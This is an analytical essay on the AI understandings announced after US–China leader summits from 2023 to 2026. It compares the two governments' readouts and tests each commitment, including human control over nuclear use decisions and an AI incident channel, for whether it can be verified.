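# US–China Leader Summits and Verifiable Commitments on Artificial Intelligence

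## The meetings, and what would count as a verifiable commitment

Chinese President Xi Jinping has met US presidents six times since November 2023, first Joe Biden twice and then Donald Trump four times. After several of those meetings, one or both governments announced an understanding about artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known is from Lima in November 2024, where Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Two months later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent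 says* (2026).

It is less clear whether any of this is a commitment that can be checked. Much of what leaders announce after a summit is at best a political commitment, which is a promise that governments mean to keep but that creates no duty under international law. Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party keeps a commitment, and then judging that evidence. After the 2023 meeting, Biden summed up his approach as "Trust, but verify", CNN (2023) reported. But verification requires a standard for judging the evidence, and that standard depends on what the two sides promised and how they worded it.

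### The meetings

| Place | Date |
|---|---|
| Woodside, California | 15 November 2023 |
| Lima, Peru | 16 November 2024 |
| Busan, South Korea | 30 October 2025 |
| Beijing | 14–15 May 2026 |
| Washington | 24–25 September 2026 |
| Shenzhen, China | November 2026 |
| Miami, Florida | 14–15 December 2026 (planned) |

The Washington dates are those of two White House events. WPLG's *Trump hails ‘truly great friendship’ with China’s Xi Jinping as summit begins* (2026) puts the leaders' talks on the Thursday, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) describes a tea the next day. The Miami dates are those of the G20 summit, the yearly gathering of large economies. Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026) reports that Trump said in early December that Xi would attend.

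The Beijing and Washington meetings were standalone visits. Most of the others are held alongside the G20 or the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) and last a few hours, which is too short to draft a careful sentence about nuclear weapons from scratch.

### How a summit produces text

Officials do most of the work before the leaders meet. After the Woodside summit, Biden said the day's results built on several months of high-level diplomacy (White House, *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference*, 2023). In September 2026, the two countries extended their trade truce by two months on the Wednesday, before Trump and Xi sat down to talk.

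The White House transcript *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024) gives an unusually clear view of the last stage. A reporter in Lima told Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, that the two sides had obviously negotiated the nuclear statement ahead of time. Sullivan did not dispute this, and answered only that they had no such agreement at Woodside and had one now. He said it would appear as an agreement "in our readout". Asked about the change of administration in Washington, he described what Biden had said to Xi and left it to the Chinese to describe Xi's side of the exchange.

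A readout is one government's published summary of a meeting, which the other side has not signed. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), some sentences describe only what Biden did, such as that he "raised concerns" or "condemned" something. Others begin "The two leaders affirmed". Only in the second kind does the White House claim that Xi agreed to anything, and that is still only the American account. Chinese readouts are one-sided in the same way, but they focus on Xi. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the date and place and then goes straight to what Xi "noted".

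A fact sheet is a government's own list of what it says a meeting achieved. *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), which the White House published after the Beijing meeting, lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI.

A joint statement is a single text that both governments have agreed and issued. The United States and China rarely produce one. When their trade negotiators did so in Geneva in May 2025, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) described it as the first joint statement on trade with China "in many years". The leaders themselves issued none after Woodside, as Good Morning America noted at the time. Sometimes there is little more than an official's spoken account, such as Bessent's television interview after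 Shenzhen.

### Why two summaries are weaker than one text

Both governments have to accept every word of a joint statement, but each can leave awkward points out of its own summary and describe the rest in its own vocabulary. When the governments publish only separate summaries, readers have to compare them to find what both sides accepted. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* lets readers do this for the 2024 meeting.

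After the Beijing meeting of May 2026, each government's account included items that the other left out. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* compares the two. The Chinese readout includes Xi's warning that mishandling Taiwan could lead to conflict, while the White House fact sheet does not mention Taiwan. The White House listed rare earths, but Beijing's main readout did not name them. Huld's *The Xi-Trump Summit* found that China's commerce ministry confirmed an agreement to expand farm trade but did not confirm the $17 billion figure. On AI, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, reports that the two presidents agreed in Beijing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue. The American fact sheet does not mention this agreement.

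Both governments announced "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" in their accounts, but they had not agreed on what they were promising. Liu writes that in Washington the phrase often implies lowering the risk between rival powers. In Beijing's usage it also means that the United States should respect China's "core interests", including Taiwan.

Separate summaries have some value as evidence. If a government reports in its own readout that its president accepted a limit, the other side can cite that record later. A limit reported only by the other government is just an allegation. A joint statement removes that doubt, but it can still be too vague to commit either government to anything.

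### The four questions

For a commitment to be verifiable in the sense used here, the answer to each of these has to be yes:

1. Did both governments state it?
2. Does it name a definite act, or a definite abstention?
3. Does it set a time or a threshold?
4. Can the other side, or an outsider, observe whether it is kept?

A promise not to do something can meet the third criterion with a threshold of zero, as a ban on all nuclear tests does, provided the text makes clear when the ban starts and what counts as a test. The fourth criterion requires that keeping the promise and breaking it would look different to someone other than the party that made it, even if checking is difficult or the result uncertain.

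A promise can fail one or more of these tests and still be worth having. Leaders may want to establish a principle first and add detail later. Sullivan defended the Lima statement in roughly this way, saying "you need to start somewhere". The tests assess whether anyone could detect a breach, not whether the leaders are sincere.

### A promise about soybeans

Trade offers a good example because tons of soybeans are easy to count. After the Busan meeting, Trump thanked Xi in *Statement on the President's Meeting with President Xi Jinping of China* (2025) for authorising the purchase of "massive amounts of Soybeans". Nobody could check that, because no quantity would clearly fall short of "massive". Within days, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) specified that China would buy at least 12 million metric tons of US soybeans in the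 last two months of 2025 and at least 25 million in each of the following three years.

The second version specifies an act, a tonnage and a date, and outsiders can check whether it is being kept. The US Department of Agriculture publishes export sales every week, and it issues daily notices, known as "flash sales", of any sale above 100,000 tons to a single destination in a single day. Agri-Pulse's *Chinese soybean purchases set to fall short of initial target* (2025) used both sources to estimate, on the day of the deadline, how much China had bought. Chinese customs figures provide a second count on arrival.

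The promise is weak on whether both governments stated it. *China's Latest Soybean Purchase Agreement Falls Short of Replacing Lost U.S. Exports*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), noted that the announcement came from the American side and that Beijing had not yet confirmed any such agreement. Early in the new year, Agri-Pulse's *Tracking China's soybean purchases* still found no public Chinese confirmation of the details and no published text.

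That gap caused trouble even for something as countable as soybeans. A "purchase" could be counted when the buyer signs, when the ship sails, or when the cargo lands. Fred Gale, a retired Department of Agriculture economist, worked out that shipments ran about six weeks behind sales and arrivals in China nearly two months behind, according to RFD-TV's *China Soybean Pledge Raises 2026 Sales Tracking Questions*. At one point, Chinese customs data showed no US soybeans arriving while American sales data showed about 4 million tons sold, as the economist Chad Hart explained in RFD-TV's *China Moves Closer to Soybean Commitment as USDA Data Catches Up*. The deadline wasn't firm either. By December 2025, Farm Policy News' *China Reaches 8 MMT of US Soybeans Purchased in 2025* gave it as the end of the "growing season" instead of the end of the year.

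A Chinese feed-industry site later counted 8.38 million tonnes of soybean imports toward the 2026 target, while American analysts would have counted them toward the 2025 target. Czapp, a commodities publication, attributed the confusion to the lack of a written agreement.

Still, these disputes are only about how to count. Both sides could cite figures, and a large enough shortfall would show up in every set.

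By contrast, no count could show whether a government had kept the promise, also from the American readout of the Lima meeting, to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". If one of the two armies began using a program that picks targets, its own government would call the program responsible and the other might call it reckless. If both governments had signed that sentence in a joint statement, it would pass the test of authorship but fail the other three.

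The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is more specific than the word "responsible" but less specific than the soybean commitment. It seems to rule out a machine making the decision to use nuclear weapons, but how much it rules out depends on what else is involved in making that decision.

### Nuclear command and control in outline

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems that detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and transmit the order. Far more is public about the American version than about the Chinese one. The American version has perhaps 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). One can think of it as four steps, the last of which is launch.

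The first step is warning. Infrared satellites detect missile launches, and ground radars track incoming missiles. Another system combines their data to assess whether an attack is under way. It uses two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, so that a fault in one kind of sensor should not by itself cause a false alarm. This step already relies heavily on software. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes early-warning programs that apply fixed rules to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators to validate. It also describes Pathfinder, a newer tool that merges data from more than 300 sensors into one picture for NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America.

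In the United States, the president alone then decides how to respond. If the sensors indicate an attack or something unusual, the president joins an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense and may consult military advisers. Those advisers must carry out whatever the president orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Software can support this decision. Mishra and Reiner expect military systems to generate and compare several courses of action within seconds, in which case the president would still choose, but from a list drawn up by a program.

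Hardened satellites and relay aircraft, some of which exist to reach submerged submarines, transmit the order to the forces. American officers quoted in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* say AI could help deliver orders quickly and securely, and insist that a machine alone will never be in a position to decide on nuclear use.

At the launch step, crews of bombers, submarines and missile silos carry out the order. The most drastic use of software at this step would be automated retaliation, in which a system fires back without waiting for a person. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, lists it among the possible uses of AI in this field, along with better communications, early warning and decision support, and stresses that the implications of these uses differ enormously.

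Taken literally, human control over "the decision" covers only the president's choice. It would rule out automated retaliation but allow programs to filter the warning data and rank the options, as long as a person gives the final order. How much control that person has depends a good deal on time. At workshops that the Federation of American Scientists (2025) reported on, presenters worried more about AI outputs meant to support a rapid decision, which nobody may have time to validate, than about outputs that people can validate without time pressure.

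## The texts of the Biden–Xi meetings, 2023 and 2024

### Woodside: an agreement to talk

A few days before Biden and Xi met at Woodside in November 2023, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons* (Patrick, Magnier and Wang, in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post) reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the presidents were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons such as drones, and in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads. That pledge would have gone much further than what they did on AI at the meeting.

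Others expected less. In Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks*, the newsletter writer Bill Bishop thought Beijing wanted a working group on AI "to complain about tech controls". The word "ban" surprised experts interviewed for Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023), because neither government had shown any sign of accepting a binding limit on its use of AI.

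Neither readout contained the ban or anything else about AI in nuclear command. In the White House readout's only sentence on AI, the leaders "affirmed the need" to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety "through U.S.-China government talks". The readout's paragraph on renewed contacts between the two armed forces did not mention AI. At his press conference, Biden promised to bring experts together to discuss "risk and safety issues", but he did not connect AI to nuclear weapons.

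According to *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the presidents "agreed to promote and strengthen dialogue and cooperation" in areas including government talks on AI and a working group on counternarcotics. In the Chinese-language account by Liu and Tan of the state news agency Xinhua, the AI item reads 建立人工智能政府间对话, "establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI". Foreign Minister Wang Yi briefed the press on more than 20 outcomes later that day. According to the ministry's *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings and Outcomes* (2023), he listed the AI talks under global governance, next to climate change and separate from the military and security items.

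Huang, Kardon and Sheehan (2023), in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*, called the outcome on AI a "modest deliverable" and found the Chinese text vaguer than the American one. It is vaguer about the purpose of the talks, since only the American sentence mentions risk and safety, but its commitment to hold them is if anything firmer. Beijing wrote that the presidents had agreed to set up a dialogue, while the White House wrote that they had affirmed a need. The White House used stronger language elsewhere in the same readout, writing that the two leaders "committed to work towards" more passenger flights.

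### From Woodside to Lima

The idea of a nuclear limit came from the United States and predated the Woodside meeting. In June 2023 Sullivan gave a speech on nuclear arms control. According to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*, the White House would seek a global accord barring AI from ever authorising nuclear use without a human in the decision loop.

Washington had already found it hard to win other countries' support for even a non-binding version. In February 2023 the State Department published a Political Declaration on the military use of AI and invited other countries to endorse it. The first version, based partly on a commitment the United States had made with Britain and France, called for "human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. By November the department had removed that passage.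 Bonnie Jenkins, its ambassador-at-large for arms control, said it might have kept otherwise willing states from signing, Breaking Defense reported.

China was harder to persuade than those states. Sullivan later said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap", according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Official talks on nuclear arms had resumed briefly in November 2023 and then stalled. The one formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, probably did not cover nuclear decisions, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

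At a conference on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 of the 100 countries present adopted a non-binding "blueprint for action" that called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. China did not sign, as GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* and Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. Two months later, in Lima, Xi accepted a sentence on the same subject.

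Most of what the public knows about the negotiation comes from Sullivan. He told PBS that it took nearly a year, but wrote in his Asialink article, *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, that it took more than a year. The longer figure would mean that the two sides were already discussing the sentence when they failed to produce one at Woodside. He also described an obstacle that had little to do with AI. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so Beijing would be visibly parting from Moscow by accepting it in an agreement with Washington.

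Why China moved between September and November is less clear. When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether Beijing had changed its position since Seoul, he said he could not speak to its decision-making, according to the White House transcript. One possible reason, based on the texts, is that the Seoul document covered "all actions" while the Lima sentence covers one decision, so China could accept the second without giving up its objection to the first. The setting may also have mattered. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that Chinese diplomacy was focused on counterbalancing American efforts to set standards for AI, especially military AI. Given that aim, Beijing would find it easier to accept a sentence it had negotiated as one of two equals than a document with dozens of other signatories. Both explanations are inferences, and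 nothing in Sullivan's accounts shows which is right.

### The Lima sentence in its several versions

The White House (2024) readout of the Lima meeting has a three-sentence paragraph on AI. The first sentence notes that each country had co-sponsored the other's UN resolution on AI, and states that the leaders affirmed the need to address AI risks, improve safety and cooperate internationally. The second states that they "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over the decision on using nuclear weapons. The third states that they stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and develop it prudently and responsibly.

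China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two official texts in English on the same day. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) is the formal readout. *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) followed about three and a half hours later. In it, the ministry's spokesperson listed the "common understandings" that the presidents had reached. The Xinhua report by Han and Yang contains the Chinese wording of the formal readout.

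| Text | The nuclear statement | AI risks and safety | Prudence in military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House readout | "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over the decision | Included | Included |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, readout | "stressed the need to maintain human control" over the decision | Absent | Absent |
| Han and Yang, Chinese text | 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定 | Absent | Absent |
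| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, overview | "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over the decision | Included | Included |

The two governments' accounts match almost clause for clause when the spokesperson's overview is included. They are close to a joint statement in substance, although neither government signed the other's text. A reader who compared only the formal readouts would conclude that China had accepted the nuclear sentence and left out the rest.

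The Chinese-language version puts the nuclear wording at the end of one long sentence about "AI governance", whereas the English translation gives it a separate sentence. The Chinese grammar therefore ties the wording more closely to AI. The Chinese also has no verb that corresponds to "stressed". Instead, the presidents "held" a series of views, the last being that human control "should" (应) continue, and the clause does not specify who should maintain it.

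The Chinese wording also allows two readings. It can mean that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, or that the two sides should uphold the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons. The second reading might extend human control to the launch itself, as well as the decision. The ministry's English translation and the American version both have the first meaning, so the ambiguity would matter only if Beijing later chose to base an argument on the Chinese text.

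The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, saw a possible sign of reluctance in the placement of the nuclear line, the last sentence in the main body of the Chinese readout. This is weak evidence, because Chinese readouts of these meetings, including the Woodside one, give Xi's remarks first, then Biden's, then the points of agreement. The ministry's initial decision to leave out the military-AI sentence is a better sign of hesitation. Zhao had noted a year earlier that China often resists language about "responsible" military technology because it considers the word politically charged and lacking in objective clarity. The spokesperson's overview nevertheless includes the word.

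### A sentence about AI that does not name AI

None of the four texts mentions AI in the nuclear statement itself. In the American readout, the sentences before and after it make the connection to AI, and Sullivan told reporters in Lima that it was "an important statement about the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine". Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), a short English item on the Chinese government's website, makes the connection explicit with the phrase "human control, instead of AI". This is a news agency's paraphrase, but it shows that Chinese official media understood the sentence as Sullivan did.

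A rule that requires human control of the decision, without mentioning AI, excludes every automatic trigger, whatever technology it uses. If the rule instead barred AI from making the decision, it would need a definition of AI, and a government could argue that some older automatic trigger fell outside it.

The verbs are weaker, because affirming a need means agreeing that something is necessary without undertaking to do it. Elsewhere in the Lima readout, the leaders also "affirmed the need" to keep military channels open, so the phrase had no special weight. "Maintain" implies that humans already have control and that nothing has to change.

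Sullivan used stronger words on PBS, where he said the presidents had agreed that their countries would, "as a matter of policy", ensure that the decision was "never" handed over to an AI. The published sentence contains no policy, no duty to ensure it and no permanent bar. The presidents or their staffs may have said these things in private, but nobody can hold a government to a promise that only the other side recalls.

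### What the sentence covers

Some press accounts also described the statement as broader than it is. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons, which is one step in command and control.

Suppose a program classifies satellite data as showing incoming missiles. It estimates the probability that the warning is correct, selects targets for a counterstrike and recommends one of three options. The president has a few minutes to decide and approves it. Other software then sends the order and guides the missiles. Both governments could say that they had kept to the Lima text because a human made the decision, even though software supplied all the president's information and carried out the order.

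The earlier commitment with Britain and France would have covered much more of this example. Its word "informing" covers the warning and the advice, and probably the choice of targets, while "executing" covers what happens after the order. American officials had therefore already published broader wording when they negotiated with China, but the Lima sentence includes neither word.

The commitment is ambiguous even about the decision itself. Neither government defined human control or said which human must have it, so a general with authority delegated in advance could satisfy the wording as well as a president. Most people would take the Lima sentence to forbid an automatic retaliation system, but a leader who switched one on during a crisis could argue that doing so was the human decision. China's position on autonomous weapons shows how much a definition can narrow a commitment. Beijing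 has supported a ban on them, but it defines them as only those systems that have no human oversight and that nobody can shut off once they are running. As Breaking Defense pointed out, this leaves out nearly everything an army would want to build.

The sentence on military AI covers both warning and targeting software, but it leaves these gaps open. It calls only for the two governments to consider the risks and be prudent, and each government judges its own prudence.

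### Did it matter?

The argument that the statement required no concessions predates the statement. Before the Woodside meeting, Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, called nuclear command "the lowest-hanging fruit" for the two countries and said that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" to keep AI away from it. Wang meant this as a reason to try, but it also supports a criticism of the statement, since a promise that everyone would accept anyway doesn't restrain anyone.

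The American record supports the critics, because for the United States the sentence repeated existing policy. The United States had made the broader commitment with Britain and France well before Lima. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* noted that the Biden administration had also ruled out such a use of AI in a national security memorandum a month before the meeting. Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI.

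Sullivan answered that China's agreement was new. He told reporters in Lima that this was the first time the two countries had made the statement, and coverage including DW's *Biden, Xi Jinping meet for the last time at Peru summit* (2024) reported it that way. In his Asialink article, he answered the objection by writing that "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit" in dealings with Beijing, least of all on security. Outside observers were surprised that the subject had come up at all. "Who knew that the rivals were even on speaking terms concerning such things?" asked *China, the US, and Averting Nuclear Gotterdammerung*, published by CEPA, an American think tank that works mainly on Europe.

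The events of the previous two years support Sullivan's point that such a promise was hard to obtain. Washington had dropped similar language from its own declaration to avoid losing signatures, the pledge that the press predicted for Woodside never came, and China did not join the Seoul text. But a promise that is hard to obtain can still be easy to keep. Sullivan's reply shows that the Chinese signal had some value to Washington, but it does not show, and he did not claim, that either military had to change a plan or give up a system.

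He also valued the statement because, he said, two nuclear powers with advanced AI ran a long-term risk if they could not agree on "basically anything" in either field. On that view, the statement's value depended on what followed it. Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported for Reuters, in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, that it was unclear whether the statement would lead to further talks. Biden had two months left in office, and Sullivan answered "No, obviously not" when asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement.

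### The four questions put to the texts

| Statement | Did both state it? | Definite act or abstention? | Time or threshold? | Can others observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside: government talks on AI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lima: human control of the nuclear decision | Yes | In part | No | No |
| Lima: prudence in military AI | Yes | No | No | No |

The Woodside sentence attracted far less attention than the Lima one but does better on these tests. Both governments announced the talks, and outsiders can see whether two delegations have met. But neither text specifies a date, the officials' rank or the number of meetings, so a single session would fulfil the commitment, and no delay, however long, would clearly break it. The American aim of improving AI safety through the talks does worse, because the Chinese readout omits it and nobody set a measure for it.

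The Lima nuclear statement passes the first test more easily than most summit language because of the spokesperson's overview. It passes the second only in part, since it rules out a machine that decides alone but doesn't define "human control" for any arrangement in which people and software share the work. On the third, the word "maintain" makes clear when the rule starts, because both governments already claimed to follow it, but without a definition of "human control" it is unclear what would break the rule.

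The fourth test is the hardest for the commitment to meet. Satellite images cannot show whether a missile base launches on the order of a president or a computer program. Neither text provides for inspections, an exchange of information or even a description of each side's own procedures. Without some access to the other's command system, each government has only the other's word that a person still makes the decision to launch.

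## The texts of the Trump–Xi meetings, 2025 and 2026

Trump's first two meetings with Xi after returning to office in January 2025 were in Busan and Beijing. The White House left AI out of its lists of results from both. In Washington in September 2026, the two governments published nearly identical sentences about AI. Their accounts differed again two months later in Shenzhen.

### Busan: chips, but not AI

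The White House fact sheet on the Busan meeting of October 2025 lists ten actions that China would take and four that the United States would take. None of them concerns AI, but some are trade measures affecting the semiconductors on which AI depends. China would drop its investigations of American chip companies and help restart shipments from Nexperia's factories in China, which make older kinds of chips. The United States would suspend for a year a rule that extends its export restrictions on certain companies to their affiliates.

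The fact sheet does not mention AI, so it does not confirm anything Beijing reported on the subject. An understanding on AI from Busan could pass the test of authorship only if an American official had put it on record elsewhere.

The fact sheet gives specific terms for other matters. The suspension of the export rule starts on 10 November 2025, and one set of American tariffs falls by 10 percentage points the same day. Only one of the AI items from the three later meetings has a date.

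### Beijing: talks that the White House did not list

The White House published its fact sheet on the Beijing meeting of May 2026 two days after the meeting ended. It leaves out the agreement to start government talks on AI.

In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed in May to hold talks on AI. It cited a Reuters report, based on several unnamed sources, that the two sides planned to hold them before Xi's visit to Washington in late September. They would discuss the risks of the most powerful models and the tensions caused by competition over AI. These would be the first US–China talks on AI under the Trump administration. The two sides had not settled the dates.

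The White House may have left the AI talks out of the fact sheet because Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, which would make talks about its risks awkward to publicize. This is a guess, since no official has explained the omission. The fact sheet's focus on trade is a less likely reason. Its title refers to results for "American Workers, Farmers, and Industry", but the White House also included non-trade agreements, such as a shared goal of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea.

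The two governments also described the Boeing order differently. *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit*, by the Washington consultancy The Asia Group, found that the White House presented it as a benefit for Americans. Chinese officials paired it with an American commitment to keep supplying engines and parts, and described the results as preliminary. The Chinese readouts also covered coordination on Ukraine, which the American fact sheet left out.

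The new Board of Trade was unlikely to discuss AI, because the White House said it would deal with "non-sensitive goods". Liu argued that this phrase left the hardest questions "outside the room", including AI, advanced semiconductors and export controls. Any discussion of AI would therefore need a separate forum.

### Washington: two lists that nearly match

Just before the September talks, Trump seemed to rule out any result on AI. "Super Intelligence (SI) will be a big topic of discussion," he wrote on social media, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is." He added that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The article also cites Bloomberg's report that he expected no move toward guardrails.

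Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent had focused on creating a channel for AI incidents when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. The White House announced the channel late on Friday, 25 September, as the visit ended. Beijing did not comment immediately, but on Saturday it released a list of eight outcomes, which Xinhua published in full as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The AI item is seventh on the list.

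*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' passages on AI, which differ in only a few places:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Their status | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Their purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" |
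| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None known | None |

The two passages follow the same order and use mostly the same words, so officials had almost certainly agreed on a draft. The result is close to an unsigned joint statement, as it was after Lima, and this time Beijing put all the shared language on AI in its main list of outcomes.

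The two lists do not match completely. For example, the White House reported that China would import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, but the Chinese list does not mention coal.

#### "Super intelligence" and AI

The White House uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, whereas in the technical literature it usually means a system far more capable than any human. The term's appearance in the fact sheet therefore does not mean that the two governments arranged to discuss only future systems. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because it makes intelligence sound "fake", according to IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Four days after the summit ended, he signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super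 Intelligence* (2026).

The American and Chinese names therefore refer to the same talks and, as the White House uses the terms, to the same technology. The executive order would make it hard for an American official to narrow the incident channel by arguing that "SI incidents" involve only the most powerful systems.

The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, CBS News reported. The Chinese list contains no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects" the change and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The name itself matters little, but anyone could check the claimed agreement against the Chinese government's next document, which showed no sign of it.

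#### "By November" and "in November"

The two dates differ slightly. A session on 20 October would have met the American date but not the Chinese one. A session on 10 November would meet the Chinese date, and also the American one unless "by November" means before the month begins. A session in December would be too late for both. On an ordinary reading, then, the two governments shared a deadline of 30 November 2026, whereas the Woodside agreement on talks had set no deadline.

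It is harder to tell what the two governments had to do by then. Neither specified who would take part in the "next exchange". In the Yonhap report carried by IANS, this means the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November. If so, a few remarks about AI between the presidents would be enough. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) paraphrases the item as the "next round" of the AI dialogue, which sounds more like a session between delegations.

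The second reading fits the texts better, because both place the sentence about the exchange directly after the one that sets up the Dialogue. The Chinese list also has a separate item for the leaders' attendance at each other's summits. Still, a government that had failed to send a delegation could claim that the Shenzhen summit counted as the exchange.

#### A channel for undefined incidents

Neither government has publicly defined an "incident". Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

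If criminals used a Chinese company's AI model to break into an American hospital's computers, Washington might call it an AI incident and expect an explanation through the channel, while Beijing might call it an ordinary crime. The example is plausible, because Bessent said in November that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. If an American laboratory lost control of a model for a few hours and then shut it down, China would probably want to know, but the two sentences do not oblige the United States to report it.

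According to Berkowitz, some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. If the comparison holds, the lack of a definition matters less, because either leader can use a hotline to raise any concern. But the channel would then be only a means of communication, and a government that never used it would break no promise. Arms-control specialists would call such a channel a confidence-building measure, which lowers the risk of misreading the other side without limiting any weapon.

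According to the Chinese list, the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Xinhua reports this in a closing paragraph, outside the eight outcomes and without mentioning AI, so it is unclear whether an incident involving military AI would be handled through the AI channel or the military one.

China's list of what both presidents accepted does not include human control, the subject of the Lima statement, although Xi did raise it. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he urged safeguards on AI at the White House while Trump resisted curbs.

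### Shenzhen: one meeting, several accounts

Trump and Xi next met on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they talked for about an hour. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

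#### Bessent's account

The claim of an agreement on military AI comes from Bessent, who gave an interview to the business channel CNBC on 20 November, after returning from the trip. According to the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he described the agreement in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
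- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These are three different rules. The first covers every military decision that a program makes, down to a single drone's choice of target. The second excludes minor actions without defining them. The third applies only to the launch of an operation, so an officer could approve an attack and leave every later choice to software.

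"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word in the Lima statement. An officer who watches a screen and could press a stop button is involved in some sense, even if the program picks targets faster than anyone can follow. Reuters also mentions "other safeguards" in the agreement but does not describe them.

Even the narrowest of Bessent's versions would go further than the Lima statement because it would also cover conventional war, where armies have much more practical use for autonomous systems. If Xi accepted this version, it would be the largest concession on military AI that either president has made to the other.

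#### Beijing's account

The Chinese account gives little support to that claim. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published on the Chinese government's website, contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The readout does not mention the military use of AI or attribute any reply on the subject to Trump.

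In the same readout, Xinhua reports that "the two sides agreed" to map out an action plan for their "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". That phrase signals a joint decision, and Xinhua does not use it for AI. In his sentence on AI, Xi only proposes what the two countries "should" do.

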